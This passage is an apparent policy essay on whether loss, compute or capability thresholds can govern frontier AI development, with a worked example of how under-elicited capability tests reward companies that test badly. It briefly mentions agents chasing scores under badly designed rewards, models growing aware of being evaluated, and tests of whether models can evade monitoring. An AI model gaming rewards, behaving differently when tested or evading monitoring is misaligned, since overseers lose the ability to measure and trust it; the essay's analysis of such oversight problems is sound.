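A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. thezvi adds that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

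A limit on loss could encourage elicitation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning or using the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models got larger, which suggests that small models with heavy post-training may be less safe. This evidence is weak because models have also become more aware of being evaluated.

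Rules based on training compute have a similar gap. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A rule that starts at that level would miss them, and Anthropic now recommends starting at $10^{25}$.

Kaplan would combine a measure of capability after post-training with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. Measuring capability after post-training would include gains that don't show up in the loss, but the result would depend on how hard somebody had tried to elicit the model's abilities.

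Suppose two companies have equally capable models and agree to stop when the time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 10 hours. One tests with 50 million tokens, measures 14 hours and stops. The other tests with 2.5 million, measures 2 hours and carries on. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the second company will not measure 10 hours for another

$$4.7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10}{2}\right) \approx 11 \text{ months}.$$

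By then, if the sevenfold gap persists, its model would have a horizon of about 70 hours with the larger budget. The rule would have stopped only the company that tested properly, which would give every company a reason to test badly.

Giving everyone the same fixed token budget would remove this advantage, but the budget would become outdated as newer models gain more from longer attempts. Kaplan's auditors could help by running the tests themselves and raising the budget over time. A rule could also require companies to show that their models are below the limit, so that a poor test counts against the company that ran it.

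Loss would still be a useful check on these tests, because bad prompting can't change it. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, scored only 137 despite its low loss. If reasoning training had added the 22 points that separate GPT-4o from o3, GPT-4.5 would have scored about 159. The true gain might have been quite different, but an auditor who saw such a low loss and such a modest score would have good reason to ask how much elicitation the company had done.
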